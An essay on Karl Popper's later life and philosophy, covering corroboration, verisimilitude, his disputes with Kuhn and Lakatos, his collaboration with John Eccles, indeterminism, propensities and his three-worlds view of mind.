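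On 28 October 1948, Popper received a cable from Otago offering him the chair of philosophy there and requesting a quick reply. John Eccles had wanted him for the post. Popper consulted Hayek, who went to the economist Lionel Robbins. Robbins drafted a letter for Popper to send to the director, saying that Popper was tempted and had to decide soon. Popper sent it on a Friday, and by the following Wednesday the appointments committee had agreed to ask the university to make him professor of logic and scientific method. His students applauded when *The Times* announced the appointment in February 1949.

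Those students were attending a fifteen-lecture course that Popper gave for many years. According to Critical Rationalism's *Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE*, he kept the same themes each year but talked about whatever was on his mind. Watkins, who had come to the School to study politics, remembered him asking whether "All men are mortal" is falsifiable. Popper imagined a man who survives every attempt to kill him, and finally an atomic bomb, and floats back to earth brushing off the dust. He paused, smiled and added that when people ask the man how he does it, he says it is easy, because he is immortal. The joke's logical point is that no observation strictly contradicts the statement, because however long someone lives, he may still die later.

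In 1950 Popper gave the ten William James Lectures at Harvard for $600 each. On the same trip he argued about indeterminism with Einstein at Princeton. The Harvard money helped him buy a secluded house at Penn in Buckinghamshire. Hayek had left for Chicago, and Popper told him in 1951 that he had no friends at the School and saw "failure wherever I look". He was also increasingly allergic to tobacco smoke, which filled the common rooms. Eventually he came in for little more than his lecture and weekly seminar, and anyone who wanted a serious conversation with him had to go to Penn.

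### The department and the seminar

Popper's department was small but attracted gifted people. J. O. Wisdom joined it in 1948. Paul Feyerabend, who had met Popper at a summer school in the Austrian village of Alpbach, came in 1952 to work on quantum mechanics. Joseph Agassi followed and became Popper's research assistant, and William Bartley arrived from Harvard in 1958. Watkins moved from the government department that same year, according to his obituary in *The Independent*. Imre Lakatos joined in 1960.

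The seminar had a reputation for treating speakers roughly. A former student recalled in Ideje.hr's *Diversity in the university* (2021) that members often discussed visitors' papers "in a no-holds-barred way". The philosopher David Armstrong went a few times and was repelled by "the discipleship and the authoritarian atmosphere". John Findlay, who had been Popper's friend in New Zealand, found him in 1951 surrounded by admirers. John Passmore reported that Popper interrupted speakers and misunderstood them, but thought Popper's own remarks were good enough to make up for it. Popper knew that something was wrong, and when he asked Watkins about it in May 1951, Watkins told him that he bullied and awed people.

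In 1958 the British Academy elected Popper a fellow, and he gave the presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. In it he contrasted the followers of Pythagoras, who preserved a doctrine, with the tradition of Thales, in which a master encouraged his pupils to criticise him. By Popper's own standard, the complaints about his seminar were serious. His theory depends on critics who can speak freely, because people rarely look hard for mistakes in ideas they are attached to. But the seminar did not produce obedient followers, as Agassi, Bartley, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Watkins all fell out with Popper, several of them after criticising his work.

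### Corroboration and severe tests

In about 1955 Popper began preparing an English edition of *Logik der Forschung*, with new notes and appendices. It came out in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He had meant to publish a long *Postscript* as well, but Bartley persuaded him that it needed much revision. Then both his retinas became detached, and after successful operations in January 1960 he could not face the proofs again. Bartley eventually edited the *Postscript*, which was published in 1982–83.

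Several of the new appendices dealt with corroboration. A theory earns more of it by passing a severe test than an easy one, and Popper now expressed severity in terms of probability. Let h be the theory, b the background knowledge that nobody is questioning for the moment, and e the predicted result. Writing p(x, y) for the probability of x given y, the severity of the test increases with the gap

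p(e, h and b) − p(e, b)

The first term is normally 1, because the theory and the background knowledge together entail the result. The second is the probability e would have had if nobody had thought of the theory. Suppose physicists who had never heard of relativity would have given a certain displacement of starlight a probability of 0.02. The gap is then 0.98, and the test is severe. If a theory predicts only a result that everyone already gave a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and passing the test means almost nothing.

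Although Popper used probabilities to measure severity, he still denied that corroboration was itself a probability. To his 1934 argument from content he added that any universal law has a probability of zero and that evidence cannot raise it. If corroboration were probability, a law that had passed every test for two centuries would therefore have no more of it than an untested guess. The zero also created a mathematical problem. If h entails e, then p(e, h) ought to be 1, but the usual formula

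p(e, h) = p(e) × p(h, e) / p(h)

gives 0/0. Popper therefore devised axioms that treat conditional probability as basic and do not require this division.

The mathematics does not require laws to have a probability of zero, so a defender of induction can give them a small positive initial probability. But Popper's argument from content does not depend on the probability being zero. "All planets move in ellipses" entails "Mars moves in an ellipse", so no evidence can make the first statement more probable than the second. Yet the first has also passed tests on Jupiter and Venus, which do not test the second, so by Popper's account it is better corroborated.

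Popper was arguing mainly against Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic that would measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the common verdict was that Carnap had won, because Popper's supposed refutations rested on fallacies or misrepresented Carnap's views. Lakatos defended Popper on different grounds, pointing out that Carnap had set out to show how facts support scientific theories and had ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. This is a fair complaint about what Carnap had achieved, though it does not repair Popper's arguments.

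Popper's measure has a difficulty of its own. He agreed that a scientist who keeps repeating the same test learns less each time, and the measure gives this result if p(e, b) rises with each success. But that would mean past successes make the next one more probable, as a believer in induction would say.

### Verisimilitude

*Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) collected Popper's essays of the previous years and added the idea of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. Popper thought that most of the great theories in the history of science were false, and he expected current ones to fail too. Because he also thought that science made progress, he needed to explain how one false theory could be better than another. In a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solar system has eight planets, so the answer "nine" is false but close to the truth. Popper first presented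 a definition of verisimilitude at a congress in Stanford in 1960.

The definition compares what follows from two theories. The true statements that follow from a theory are its truth content, and the false ones are its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if:

1. every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A;
2. every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B; and
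3. A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

In other words, A gets at least as much right as B and no more wrong, and does strictly better on one count. Popper considered this a major achievement. It also allowed him to say that corroboration, which in 1934 he had not taken as any indication of truth, was an indicator of verisimilitude.

When Popper visited Otago in 1973, Pavel Tichý showed him that, under the definition, a false theory can never be closer to the truth than another theory. David Miller proved this independently. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof for two false theories. The third condition can hold in two ways, and each leads to a contradiction.

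Suppose first that A has a true consequence a that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence f. A entails the conjunction "a and f", which is false because f is false. B does not entail this conjunction, because B does not entail a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and the second condition fails. For example, let B be "There are nine planets" and let A be "There are nine planets and the Earth has one moon". A adds only a truth to B, but it also has a new false consequence, A itself.

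Now suppose that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. For any false consequence f of A, the conditional "if f, then g" is true, because in standard logic a conditional with a false first part is true. B entails this conditional because B entails g. A does not entail it, because A entails f and would then entail g too. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and the first condition fails. For example, let A be "There are nine planets" and let B add that the Earth has two moons. B adds only a falsehood, but it gains the true consequence "If there are nine planets, the Earth has two moons".

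If B is true instead, it has no false consequences, so a false A fails the second condition. The definition therefore cannot rank false theories, which was mainly what Popper wanted it to do. He had also proposed a numerical version based on the improbability of a theory's content, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it fails for false theories too.

Popper calmly admitted the mistake. He suggested that the problem might be solvable only relative to the questions scientists are trying to answer, and he said the idea was useful even without a formal definition. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls this reaction disappointing. His response seems reasonable for ordinary comparisons, since people judged some maps better than others long before anyone could define accuracy. But Popper had also claimed that passing severe tests indicates closeness to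 the truth, and an intuitive notion gives that claim very little support.

### Kuhn's challenge

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that nothing in the history of science looks like falsification by direct comparison with nature. In what he called normal science, researchers accept a shared framework, or paradigm, and try to make nature fit it. If an experiment goes wrong, they blame the experimenter and keep the paradigm. They replace it only in rare revolutions. Popper replied at a colloquium that Lakatos organised in London in July 1965. He agreed that normal science exists but called it a danger to science and civilisation. Ravetz thought this was a good point but that Popper's case for it was peculiarly weak, because his evidence of dogmatic teaching was a remark a colleague had made some thirty years before. Popper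 could consistently accept much of Kuhn's description, since his own rules concern how scientists ought to work. But if physicists achieved so much while ignoring those rules, he needed to explain why they would have done better by following them.

### The break with Lakatos

Lakatos tried to find a position between the two. He had been an official in Hungary's communist government until it imprisoned him in 1950. After his release he came across Popper's criticism of Marxism in the library of the Hungarian Academy of Science, and he fled the country after the uprising of 1956. His early work extended Popper's method of conjecture and refutation to mathematics, and Popper called it "a flawless piece of art". He and Popper were close for several years. In January 1965 Popper told Lakatos about a letter from Downing Street that Popper's wife had mistaken for a tax demand. The letter was about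 a knighthood, which Popper received that March.

In the late 1960s Lakatos turned to the empirical sciences and began to compete with Popper. When the Library of Living Philosophers planned a volume on Popper's work, Popper suggested that Lakatos collect his scattered criticisms for it. The resulting essay, "Popper on Demarcation and Induction", first ranked Popper with Hume and Kant, then attacked his solutions to both problems in its title.

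Popper had challenged psychoanalysts to say what evidence would refute psychoanalysis itself, not just a particular diagnosis. Lakatos put the same question to Newtonians, who could always blame an auxiliary assumption, as they had with Uranus. This did not work for Mercury, whose orbit shifts slowly in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers knew this for decades and kept the theory until Einstein provided a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to do so, and that Popper's rules implied they were irrational.

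Lakatos proposed to judge whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of others that they adjust when predictions fail. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to surprising predictions and some of these come true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures after the event, as he thought Marxists had done.

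Popper replied in print that if the first criticism were true, his philosophy of science would be not only mistaken but "completely uninteresting". He had better answers available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on Popper's view scientists do not abandon a falsified theory until they have a better one, so astronomers could keep using Newton's theory while they looked for its successor. It is also hard to see what a Newtonian could adjust if the planets began to move in squares. Still, Lakatos had found a real weakness, because Popper demanded that psychoanalysts say in advance what would make them give up their theory, and Newtonians had never done so.

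The second criticism was that Popper's 1934 treatment of induction gave no reason to rely on a theory because it had passed tests. By 1963 Popper also held that science aims at truth, and Lakatos asked why anyone should expect Popper's rules to serve that aim. He said Popper needed a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a conjectural principle that well-corroborated theories tend to be closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos needed the same principle, since progressive programmes could also lead away from the truth.

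Harré (1994), in *Obituary*, argued that even refutation depends on induction, because it assumes that a hypothesis that failed today will not become true tomorrow. This objection applies to someone who avoids a refuted theory in practice because he expects it to go on failing, but not to laws that claim to hold at all times, since one exception makes such a law false for good.

Popper never explicitly answered this part of Lakatos's essay. He retired in September 1969, though The Independent gives the year as 1970, and spent the autumn teaching at Brandeis University in Massachusetts because he thought his pension inadequate. On 30 October he sent Lakatos a furious letter after skimming another of Lakatos's papers, a long chapter for a book on Kuhn. In January 1970 he returned to his old seminar, which Lakatos and Watkins now ran, to speak about induction. Lakatos had told him that he would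 have to leave ten minutes early. Popper talked until then without mentioning the criticisms, and he never attended the seminar again. He begins *Objective Knowledge* (1972) by saying he thinks he has solved the problem of induction. He removed a reference to Lakatos from the book but left the entry in the index.

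## Indeterminism, the mind and the work with John Eccles, to 1994

### Eccles and the synapse

John Eccles, an Australian, was professor of physiology at the University of Otago when his colleague Norman Edson told him about a philosopher in Christchurch who was causing a stir among scientists. They invited Popper to give five lectures in Dunedin, offering him a bed at Eccles's house and a second-class railway fare. In his memoir, published in Eccles, Mennis and Chalcroft's *My Life-long Search for the "Self" in Ourselves* (2025), Eccles says he first met Popper at Dunedin station on 22 May 1945. New Zealand Science Review, which printed notes of the lectures, gives the same week. Some accounts date the meeting to 1944, perhaps because of an essay, reprinted in Critical Rationalism's *Sir John Eccles on falsification*, in which Eccles described the beliefs he held "until 1944" and then what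 Popper taught him.

Eccles studied synapses, the junctions where a nerve cell acts on another cell. Henry Dale and Otto Loewi had strong evidence that at some of these junctions the nerve releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. Eccles thought chemical transmission was too slow for the brain and spinal cord, where he believed the electric current of the arriving impulse excited the next cell directly. By 1945 the evidence was turning against him. Popper told him that there was no disgrace in having a hypothesis refuted, and urged him to state his own precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. Between June and December Popper sent him fourteen letters, 73 pages in all. Two of them criticised the draft of a paper that Eccles published in *Nature* that December.

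In 1947 Eccles and Chandler Brooks extended the electrical theory to inhibition. When one muscle contracts, the opposing muscle has to relax, so nerve impulses must be able to quieten a cell as well as excite it. Eccles and Brooks proposed that a small intermediate cell, a Golgi cell, passed current to the outside of the motor nerve cell and made it harder to excite. For four years they and others tested the idea with electrodes placed near the cells, but the results were inconclusive.

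By 1951 Lawrence Brock had learnt to make glass electrodes with tips half a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and the physicist Jack Coombs had built the amplifier they required. On the night of 20 August they got an electrode into a motor nerve cell in the spinal cord of an anaesthetised cat. The cell drove a muscle at the back of the thigh, and they planned to inhibit it by stimulating the nerve from the opposing muscle at the front. The inside of a resting motor nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative, and the cell fires when this voltage moves far enough towards zero. According to the Golgi-cell theory, the current would make the inside of the cell briefly more positive, so the trace on the screen would go up. A chemical acting on the cell's own membrane would make the inside more negative, and the trace would go down. When they stimulated the nerve, the trace went down, as the chemical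 explanation predicted.

The dip was almost a mirror image of the rise they had recorded when they excited such cells. Eccles concluded that excitation and inhibition were both chemical. The result refuted his theory of inhibition outright, but he drew his conclusion about excitation by analogy, since the earlier recordings had fitted either theory. Curtis and Andersen report in *John Carew Eccles 1903-1997* that Dale compared the change of mind to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus. Bell (2022), in *Sir John Carew (Jack) Eccles (1903–1997)*, places the experiment at the junction between nerve and muscle, but Eccles had already accepted chemical transmission there by 1949. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1963.

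Eccles gave Popper much of the credit, writing that Popper's teaching had let him accept joyfully the death of a "brain child" he had nurtured for almost two decades. Borck (2017), in *Soups and Sparks Revisited*, however, finds that Popper hardly changed how Eccles experimented, and that his immediate effect was to help Eccles present his evidence more persuasively. Casey (2009), in *Against the materialists*, documents Popper's direct involvement in the dispute and argues that his ideas helped Eccles escape a failing research programme.

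Borck seems right about the experiments. Eccles had accepted chemical transmission from nerve to muscle in 1942, with some misgiving, three years before he met Popper. In the 1945 paper that Popper encouraged, he applied the electrical theory to muscle again, which he later called the paper's one serious defect. Afterwards, he and his colleagues mostly reported results that agreed with the theory. The new electrode finally allowed them to test it decisively. Popper's influence shows more clearly in how Eccles responded to the result. He had stated the theory so definitely that a single trace could contradict it, and when one did, he gave up the theory that night.

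### Prediction and the open future

In London, Popper returned to physics. Many physicists thought that quantum theory had established indeterminism, the view that the past and the laws of nature do not fix every future event. In a two-part 1950 paper, Popper argued that even Newton's physics leaves some events unpredictable.

Popper imagined a machine that obeys Newton's laws and calculates the future from a description of the present. To predict its own next state, it must take in a description of its present state. But doing so changes the machine, which makes the description out of date. Correcting the description changes the machine again, and it cannot finish the calculation until the event it was meant to predict has happened. Another machine could observe it from outside, but that machine could not predict itself either. So no machine that is part of the world can predict everything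 in the world. Popper had used a similar argument against historicism, based on the claim that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow.

That year he gave a seminar talk on indeterminism at Princeton, with Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr in the audience. Watkins, in *Karl Raimund Popper*, reports that Bohr took over the discussion. Six hours after the start, only Einstein and Popper remained to listen to Bohr at the blackboard, and Einstein whispered, "He's mad". Popper also met Einstein privately three times and tried to argue him out of determinism. Popper called him Parmenides, after the Greek philosopher who held that change is an illusion, because Einstein pictured the universe as a four-dimensional block in which the future already exists. Popper later pointed to evidence that his arguments may have had some influence on Einstein.

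A determinist can accept everything Popper said about the machine. A clock's springs and wheels may fix where its hands will be tomorrow, even though the clock cannot predict itself. Perhaps the whole future is fixed in the same way, even though nobody inside the world can work it out.

Popper replied in *The Open Universe* (1982), which he had drafted in the 1950s as part of the *Postscript*. He distinguished what he called "scientific" determinism from metaphysical determinism. The first holds that anyone with good enough data and the right laws could predict any event as precisely as they liked. The second holds only that the future is fixed, whether or not anyone could predict it. He thought his argument refuted "scientific" determinism. He added that this doctrine requires people to be able to work out in advance how accurate their data must be, and that they cannot always do so even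 in classical mechanics. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard had shown in 1898 that for some moving bodies, even the smallest error in the starting point eventually ruins the prediction.

Popper admitted that nobody can test metaphysical determinism. But he thought people had believed it mainly because science predicted so well, so once "scientific" determinism failed, determinists had to supply another reason. One such reason is that Newton's equations generally allow only one continuation from a given state, whether or not anyone can calculate it. Popper answered that theories are nets people make to catch the world, and that the world need not share the features of the net. This is a fair reply, but it also counts against anyone who infers an open future from quantum theory. His arguments remove a good reason for believing in determinism but don't show that it is false.

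### From frequencies to propensities

Popper also changed his mind about probability. In *Logik der Forschung* he had treated the probability of an outcome as the proportion of times it would occur if the experiment were repeated endlessly. In the 1950s he came to see it as a propensity, meaning a tendency of the experimental set-up itself to produce the outcome.

Popper's main example was a loaded die that lands on six in a quarter of all throws. Suppose someone makes a very long series of throws with it but uses a fair die for three of them. The proportion of sixes is still a quarter, because three throws make no difference in so long a series. If probability is simply the proportion in the series, then the probability of a six on each of those three throws is also a quarter, but everyone would say it is a sixth. A defender of frequencies can reply that these throws belong to a different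 series, made only with a fair die. But that series may consist of only these three throws. The only reason to assign them to it is that someone threw a fair die, so the die and the way of throwing it already determine the probability.

According to Watkins, this change was connected with Popper's indeterminism. A frequency of one half is compatible with a hidden cause for every outcome. But Popper understood a propensity of one half to give both outcomes the same weight on each occasion, so that nothing settles in advance which will occur. The die example does not prove that such propensities exist, because a determinist can say that the exact speed and angle of the hand fix every throw, and that "a sixth" describes only what people know about the set-up. Popper's stronger case was quantum physics, where he wanted probabilities to describe the apparatus rather than the observer's ignorance.

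In August 1988 Popper spoke at the World Congress of Philosophy in Brighton. The Soviet delegation was supposed to translate the talks into and out of Russian, but it apparently went sightseeing on the day that Popper, who had written *The Open Society*, was to speak. An expanded version of his address appeared in *A World of Propensities* (1990). In it he extended the idea of propensities from experiments to the whole world, arguing that propensities are as real as forces and change as situations change. For example, a man's chance of living another twenty years depends on his health and on whether someone develops a new medicine in the meantime.

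### Clouds, clocks and control

Popper addressed the problem that indeterminism alone does not make people free in "Of Clouds and Clocks", a 1965 lecture at Washington University. A person has no more control over a decision that results from a random event in the brain than over one fixed by the past.

Popper used "clouds" to mean things that are irregular and hard to predict, such as a swarm of gnats, and "clocks" to mean things that run regularly. Determinists believe that every cloud would prove to be a clock if people knew enough about it. Popper proposed the opposite, that even clocks are slightly cloudy, because they consist of huge numbers of particles that are not perfectly regular.

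He then asked how something abstract could affect a physical body. He took the case of the physicist Arthur Compton, who had agreed by letter to lecture at Yale at five o'clock on a certain November day. Someone who knew of the promise could predict where Compton's body would be at that hour, while a physicist who knew only about the particles in it would have no hope of doing so. Popper's answer was "plastic control", in which a plan guides a person's behaviour without dictating each movement, and the person can revise the plan in light of the results. His simplest example was a soap bubble. The film holds the air in and the air keeps the film stretched, so each controls the other. This shows that control need not be as rigid as a clock's, but it does not explain how a promise can move a body, because both the film and the air are physical.

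Popper thought that plastic control had developed through evolution, and he had largely neglected evolution in his earlier work. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he had endorsed a remark that dismissed the conflict between Darwinism and Christianity as "a storm in a Victorian tea-cup", and he apologised for this in the lecture. But he found Darwin's theory hard to fit into his philosophy of science and called natural selection almost a tautology, a view he withdrew in 1977. In a lecture of 1961 he had suggested that an animal's control system evolves ahead of its limbs and muscles, because strength that an animal cannot control may kill it, while being able to control more strength than it has does it little harm. Watkins admired this hypothesis and named it the Spearhead Model, though Popper himself forgot having proposed it.

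### Worlds 1, 2 and 3

From the later 1960s Popper divided reality into three parts. World 1 contains physical things, World 2 mental states, and World 3 the objective contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. A printed copy of Newton's *Principia* belongs to World 1, a student's experience of reading it to World 2, and the theory it contains to World 3.

His best argument for World 3 was that people make discoveries about their own inventions. They invented the counting numbers but did not decide which would be prime. Christian Goldbach's question, whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes, arose from the numbers themselves and existed before he asked it. Theories can also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. The logician Gottlob Frege's system contained a contradiction for years before Bertrand Russell discovered it and told him.

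Popper held that World 3 affects World 1 only through World 2. Engineers who understand a theory can use it to build a bridge, but the theory has no effect on the steel until somebody thinks about it. When asked whether World 3 ever initiates anything, he answered, "I don't think so". A critic can grant that theories have unnoticed consequences and still deny that they are a separate part of reality, since people and their brains seem to do the physical work. Popper replied that an explanation of why an engineer made a girder thicker has to mention what the theory implies as well as what the engineer felt.

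This account of theories depends on the older problem of how thoughts can move bodies. Popper was an interactionist, meaning he believed that mind and body are distinct and that each acts on the other. Most people associate this view with Descartes, and Gilbert Ryle had mocked it as the "ghost in the machine". Watkins recalled a talk in which Popper contrasted his views with Ryle's, while his listeners kept asking where Ryle had denied any of the views Popper described as his own. Finally Popper said that he believed in the ghost in the machine, and they conceded that Ryle had denied that.

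### *The Self and Its Brain*

Eccles had believed in a soul distinct from the brain since he was a medical student, long before he met Popper. In 1977 they published *The Self and Its Brain*. Popper wrote the first part, on the philosophy and history of the mind-body problem, and Eccles wrote the second, on the brain. The third consists of conversations they recorded at Bellagio in Italy in 1974.

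Popper compared the self to a pianist and the brain to the piano. He thought that children acquire selves, rather than being born with them, by learning a language and coming to understand that they have a past and a future. In his view, World 3 therefore helps to make the self. He drew on his former teacher Karl Bühler's account of language, adding argument as a further function. He did not try to explain exactly how the self acts on nerve cells.

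Eccles proposed that the self-conscious mind scans groups of cells in the cortex, selects from their activity and alters it. He called these regions the liaison brain and placed them mainly in the hemisphere that controls speech. He thought the mind itself gives experience its unity, because he could find no place in the brain where all the signals come together.

Popper and Eccles also disagreed about religion. Eccles believed in God and a supernatural soul, while Popper was an agnostic. Closer To Truth's *Popper and Eccles Interactionist Dualism Three Worlds and the Liaison Brain* notes that Popper did not share Eccles's eventual belief in personal survival after death, and that reviewers complained that the two men had neither reconciled their halves of the book nor criticised each other sharply. The lack of sharp criticism was strange for Popper, because Eccles was proposing a definite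 mechanism on very little evidence, and more than thirty years earlier Popper had taught him to look for the experiment that would refute such a proposal.

The most serious objection to interactionism comes from physics. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a mental cause is unnecessary. And if a mind could act on a nerve cell from outside the physical world, it would seem to add energy to that world, violating the conservation of energy. Popper replied that nobody has proved that the physical world, which he called World 1, is closed to outside influences. Physicists once thought that bodies could act on each other only by pushing, and then had to accept gravity and electromagnetism. He also suggested that energy might be conserved only on average, or that a gain in one part of the brain might be balanced by a loss nearby.

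This shows that interaction is possible but gives no reason to believe it happens. Gravity was accepted because Newton could calculate its effects, and Popper offered no comparable law for the mind. His suggestion about energy is also hard to test unless someone says how large the departures would be and where to look for them. Eccles kept looking for a mechanism and turned to quantum physics. In *How the Self Controls Its Brain* (1994), he proposed mental units called psychons, which he linked to bundles of nerve-cell branches in the cortex. According to Bell, other researchers largely ignored these ideas.

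In *The Self and Its Brain*, Popper discussed a challenge from the mathematician Alan Turing, which he summarised as follows: specify what a human being can do that a computer cannot, and someone will build a computer that does it. Popper advised against accepting the challenge, because any specification precise enough to answer it could in principle be used to write the program. He also said that the challenge concerned behaviour, including speech, and not experience, since it is easy to make a machine report a toothache. He predicted that people would not build electronic computers with conscious experience, and called the computer a glorified pencil. He thought that brains evolved mainly to keep an organism alive, and that anyone who wanted to make a mind would probably have to make something living first. His prediction about conscious computers is difficult to test by his own standards,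 because he had already conceded that a computer without experience could show any behaviour that could be specified.

The book's reception was largely negative. Casey argues that critics misunderstood what Popper and Eccles were trying to do, and that the question of mind was central to all of Popper's philosophy. Eccles continued to regard the book as a bastion of dualism.

### The last years

Popper also kept working on his older problems after he retired. At a conference on his philosophy at the London School of Economics in 1980, Adolf Grünbaum presented counter-examples to Popper's claim that Freud's hypotheses are untestable. Popper surprised the audience by saying that he might have to eat humble pie.

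In 1983 he and David Miller published a new argument against induction in *Nature*. Let h be "All swans are white" and e be "All observed swans are white". Learning e makes h more probable, which looks like inductive support. But h is equivalent to the conjunction of e and "h if e", and Popper and Miller took "h if e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. Suppose that h has a probability of 0.2 and e of 0.5. Once e is known, the probability of h rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while that of "h if e" falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The evidence therefore counts against the part that goes beyond it. The arithmetic is correct, but a believer in induction can dispute the way Popper and Miller split h into parts. Most people would say that what goes beyond the evidence is "All unobserved swans are white", and the argument does not rule out that e makes this more probable.

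Popper's wife died in 1985 after a long illness. He sold the house at Penn, moved to Kenley, south of London, and for a few months directed a new branch of the Boltzmann Institute in Vienna. The Independent lists a fellowship at the Hoover Institution in Stanford from 1986 until his death in 1994.

Popper became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1976. Miller, in *Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, calls him the only philosopher in modern times whom the Society elected mainly for his philosophy. He also received the Sonning Prize in 1973, became a Companion of Honour in 1982 and won the Kyoto Prize in 1992. Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, publicly praised him as a champion of the open society. Václav Havel and the Dalai Lama were among the public figures who sought him out.

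In 1993 the journal *Theoretical Medicine* published a discussion of the mind–brain problem between Popper and two Swedish researchers, B. I. B. Lindahl and Peter Århem. Popper now compared the mind to a physical force. He said that both have a location but no extension, and that neither is a body, though both depend on bodies, act on them and can be affected by them. He again used Hadamard's theorem to support indeterminism and criticised the idea that the mind is a computer. The comparison with forces makes it easier to imagine how a mind could move a body. But physicists can measure forces, so if the mind is like one, they should be able to detect it in the brain. It also becomes less clear why the mind should not belong to World 1.
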